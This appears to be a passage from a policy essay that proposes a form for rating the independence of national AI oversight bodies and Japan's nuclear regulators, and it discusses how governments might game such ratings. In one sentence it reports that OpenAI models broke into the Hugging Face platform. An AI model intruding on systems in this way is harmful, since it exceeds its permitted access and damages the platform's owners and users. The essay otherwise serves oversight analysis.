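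A year without a costly finding is also evidence, though weaker. It multiplies the odds that the authority is honest by 0.8 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82. After five such years, the chance of concealment would rise from 30% to about 54%, and the verifier would need 27 inspections. The 20% and 2% are guesses, and they should be lower in a country with few labs or little to report. If the verifier writes its guesses down, it has to defend them, which makes them harder for a government to influence than a general feeling of trust.

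### A one-page assessment form

An AI verifier could use a short form to decide how much to inspect, much as nuclear inspectors weigh a state's accounting system under paragraph 81 of the IAEA's model agreement. The verifier would fill in the form for each authority once a year and whenever the authority's leader or legal position changes.

| Heading | Question | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | What would the government lose from a bad finding? | Little | A large stake in a lab, an industry or a military supplier |
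| Location | Does an office that promotes, funds or buys AI supervise the authority? | No | Yes |
| Protections | Could ministers replace the head, cut the budget or hold back a report without breaking the law? | No, and recent practice agrees | Yes, or they already have |
| Openness to audit | Can outsiders choose which files, staff and sites to examine? | Yes, at short notice | No, or the authority has stopped publishing |
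| Bypass routes | Would the verifier hear of a breach if the authority kept quiet? | Yes, from several sources | Probably not |
| Costly findings | Has the authority published a finding that hurt its own government? | Yes, recently and more than once | No |

Anything in between is rated "mixed". If the state refuses to answer a question, the rating should be "poor", since otherwise secrecy would improve its score. Below the ratings, the form should list the evidence for each one and name the finding the government would most want to suppress.

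The verifier should consider the ratings for interests, location and protections together rather than add all the ratings into a total, because a government that rates poorly on all three has a reason to suppress a finding, an office through which to do it and no law to stop it. If all three are poor, the verifier should inspect as many sites as it would without an authority, 32 in the example, until at least one of them improves. Otherwise it can inspect fewer, and how many fewer depends on the other headings.

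### The form applied to five bodies

None of these bodies reports to an AI verifier. The two Japanese nuclear regulators show how the form applies to a regulator known to have failed and to its replacement. For these two, "AI" in the form's questions means "nuclear power". The other three are candidates for the role, described as they stood in early December 2026.

| | NISA in 2010 | Japan's NRA | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
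|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Location | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Protections | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Openness to audit | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Bypass routes | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |
| Costly findings | Mixed | Good | Poor | Mixed | Too early |

#### Japan's two regulators

An assessor using the form in 2010 would have given NISA no credit, because its interests, location and protections were all poor. The assessor would have rated it "mixed" on three other points, based on an IAEA review, a reporting channel for workers and the announcement about TEPCO. Those ratings are a warning that an authority can look better than it is. The assessor could not have known that NISA kept no records of its requests to operators about tsunamis, and with hindsight its openness deserves a "poor"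 for that reason.

The NRA, its successor, works under a government with much the same interests. The state took a majority stake in TEPCO after the accident. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government has also sped up reactor restarts as energy costs rise, the Associated Press reports. The NRA still refused to allow a restart at Tsuruga and kept a TEPCO plant closed for more than two years, so it gets a "good" for costly findings. Its protections get only a "mixed" because the government moved the limit on reactor lifetimes into a law that another ministry administers.

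The bypass rating is based on Hamaoka. An outside committee found that employees there felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the earthquake data, according to World Nuclear News. A whistleblower eventually reached the NRA, but only after it had relied on the company's figures for more than a decade.

#### CAISSI

CAISSI has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its safety reports, and it is now less clear who supervises it. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had reportedly asked labs to keep new models from British testers. If both reports are right, Cairncross would have influence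 over both the American tests and the access foreign testers would need to check the results.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Whom the center reports to matters much more than that label. ABC News also reported that President Trump asked the leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

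CAISSI's only rating above "poor" is due to oversight from outside the centre. American labs that sell in Europe have to answer questions from the EU AI Office, so another government can sometimes learn what CAISSI doesn't publish.

#### UK AISI

Formally, UK AISI is no more independent than CAISSI. Its website describes it as a directorate of the science department and announces a closer research partnership with Google DeepMind, the lab on which a British authority would most need to report. In September its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Both arrangements could improve the institute's work, but they leave little distance between it and the lab or ministers.

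*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that labs will show the institute new models or disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from a lab's. The committee also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers.

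The institute does better on what it tells the public. In May it published tests showing that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. *Artificial intelligence update*, by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), lists the summer's incidents with AI agents, including one that the institute itself had reported. Reporting it must have been uncomfortable, and the institute deserves some credit. But the report mainly hurt the institute itself, and publishing a critical finding about DeepMind, or about a lab whose investment ministers want, would be a harder test.

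Britain's interests also reach beyond the institute. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public funder of advanced research, has taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep both jobs. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She also asked the government at what point stepping aside from particular decisions would no longer be enough. ARIA does not test models for the state, but a foreign reader of British reports would want this link in the inventory.

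#### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission wanted more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, including their number and where they affected Europe.

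However, an authority can have powers over labs without being protected from ministers or commissioners, and the form treats the two separately. The office works in a department that also promotes European AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office briefed an advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work at a single meeting in November. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to develop the ability to check those claims, including figures for computing power.

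The office rates "poor" for bypass routes because the new channels it opened all lead to the Commission. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes these channels, which are for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on others' models. They help the Commission find out what a lab is hiding, but would not help an international verifier find out what the Commission is hiding. Even with these channels, the office can miss things. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI models had broken into the platform Hugging Face.

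So far the office has questioned American companies, which does little harm to European governments' interests. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, so leaving the rating for "costly findings" blank seems fairer than marking it "poor". The rating should change quickly if the office has reason to investigate Mistral and doesn't.

### Where the ratings are judgements

Some entries are largely factual and easy to check, such as whether UK AISI has a statute or whether NISA belonged to a ministry. Others depend on the assessor's judgment. Someone who thinks Britain's hopes for investment matter more than its shortage of national labs would rate UK AISI's interests "poor". The NRA's openness could be "good" because it streams its meetings, or worse than "mixed" if reports of private discussions beforehand are accurate. The EU AI Office's location is "poor" under the form's wording,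 but the office oversees mostly American labs, so it is under less pressure than CAISI.

Two people from different countries should therefore fill in the form separately and publish their disagreements. If one rates an authority's protections "good" and the other "poor", averaging the ratings would hide a disagreement that an auditor should investigate. The authority should be able to reply publicly but not to approve the ratings, and a rival state should not be able to lower them without giving evidence.

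### How a government might game the form

A government that knows how its authority will be assessed can give better answers without making the authority more independent. It can move its shares in a lab to a public fund that takes orders from the same minister, or replace them with warrants that don't appear in the list of shareholdings. It can also set up a formally independent commission, staff it with officials on loan from the trade ministry and appoint a loyal chair for a secure ten-year term. The secure term, which is meant to protect the chair's independence, would then protect someone loyal to the government.

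An authority could also easily stage this record. It could announce a heavy fine against a small lab, or against one that has quarrelled with the government, and present it as proof of independence. It could also publish a harmless mistake of its own. To limit this, the verifier should use the inventory to weigh each finding by how much it harmed the government's interests, and give more credit to findings made before the government knew its authority was being rated.

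Openness is harder to fake if the verifier chooses which files and sites to inspect, but a government can still keep good records on everything except the project it wants to hide. The form should therefore list what the assessors asked for and did not get, with dates. Some checks should also stay out of the published form. If a state knows that assessors will compare the penalties for late declarations, it can make those penalties equal and instead favour some labs by giving them more time to correct mistakes. The verifier could draw up a list of such comparisons in advance, pick a few at random each year and reveal them only after it has collected the data.
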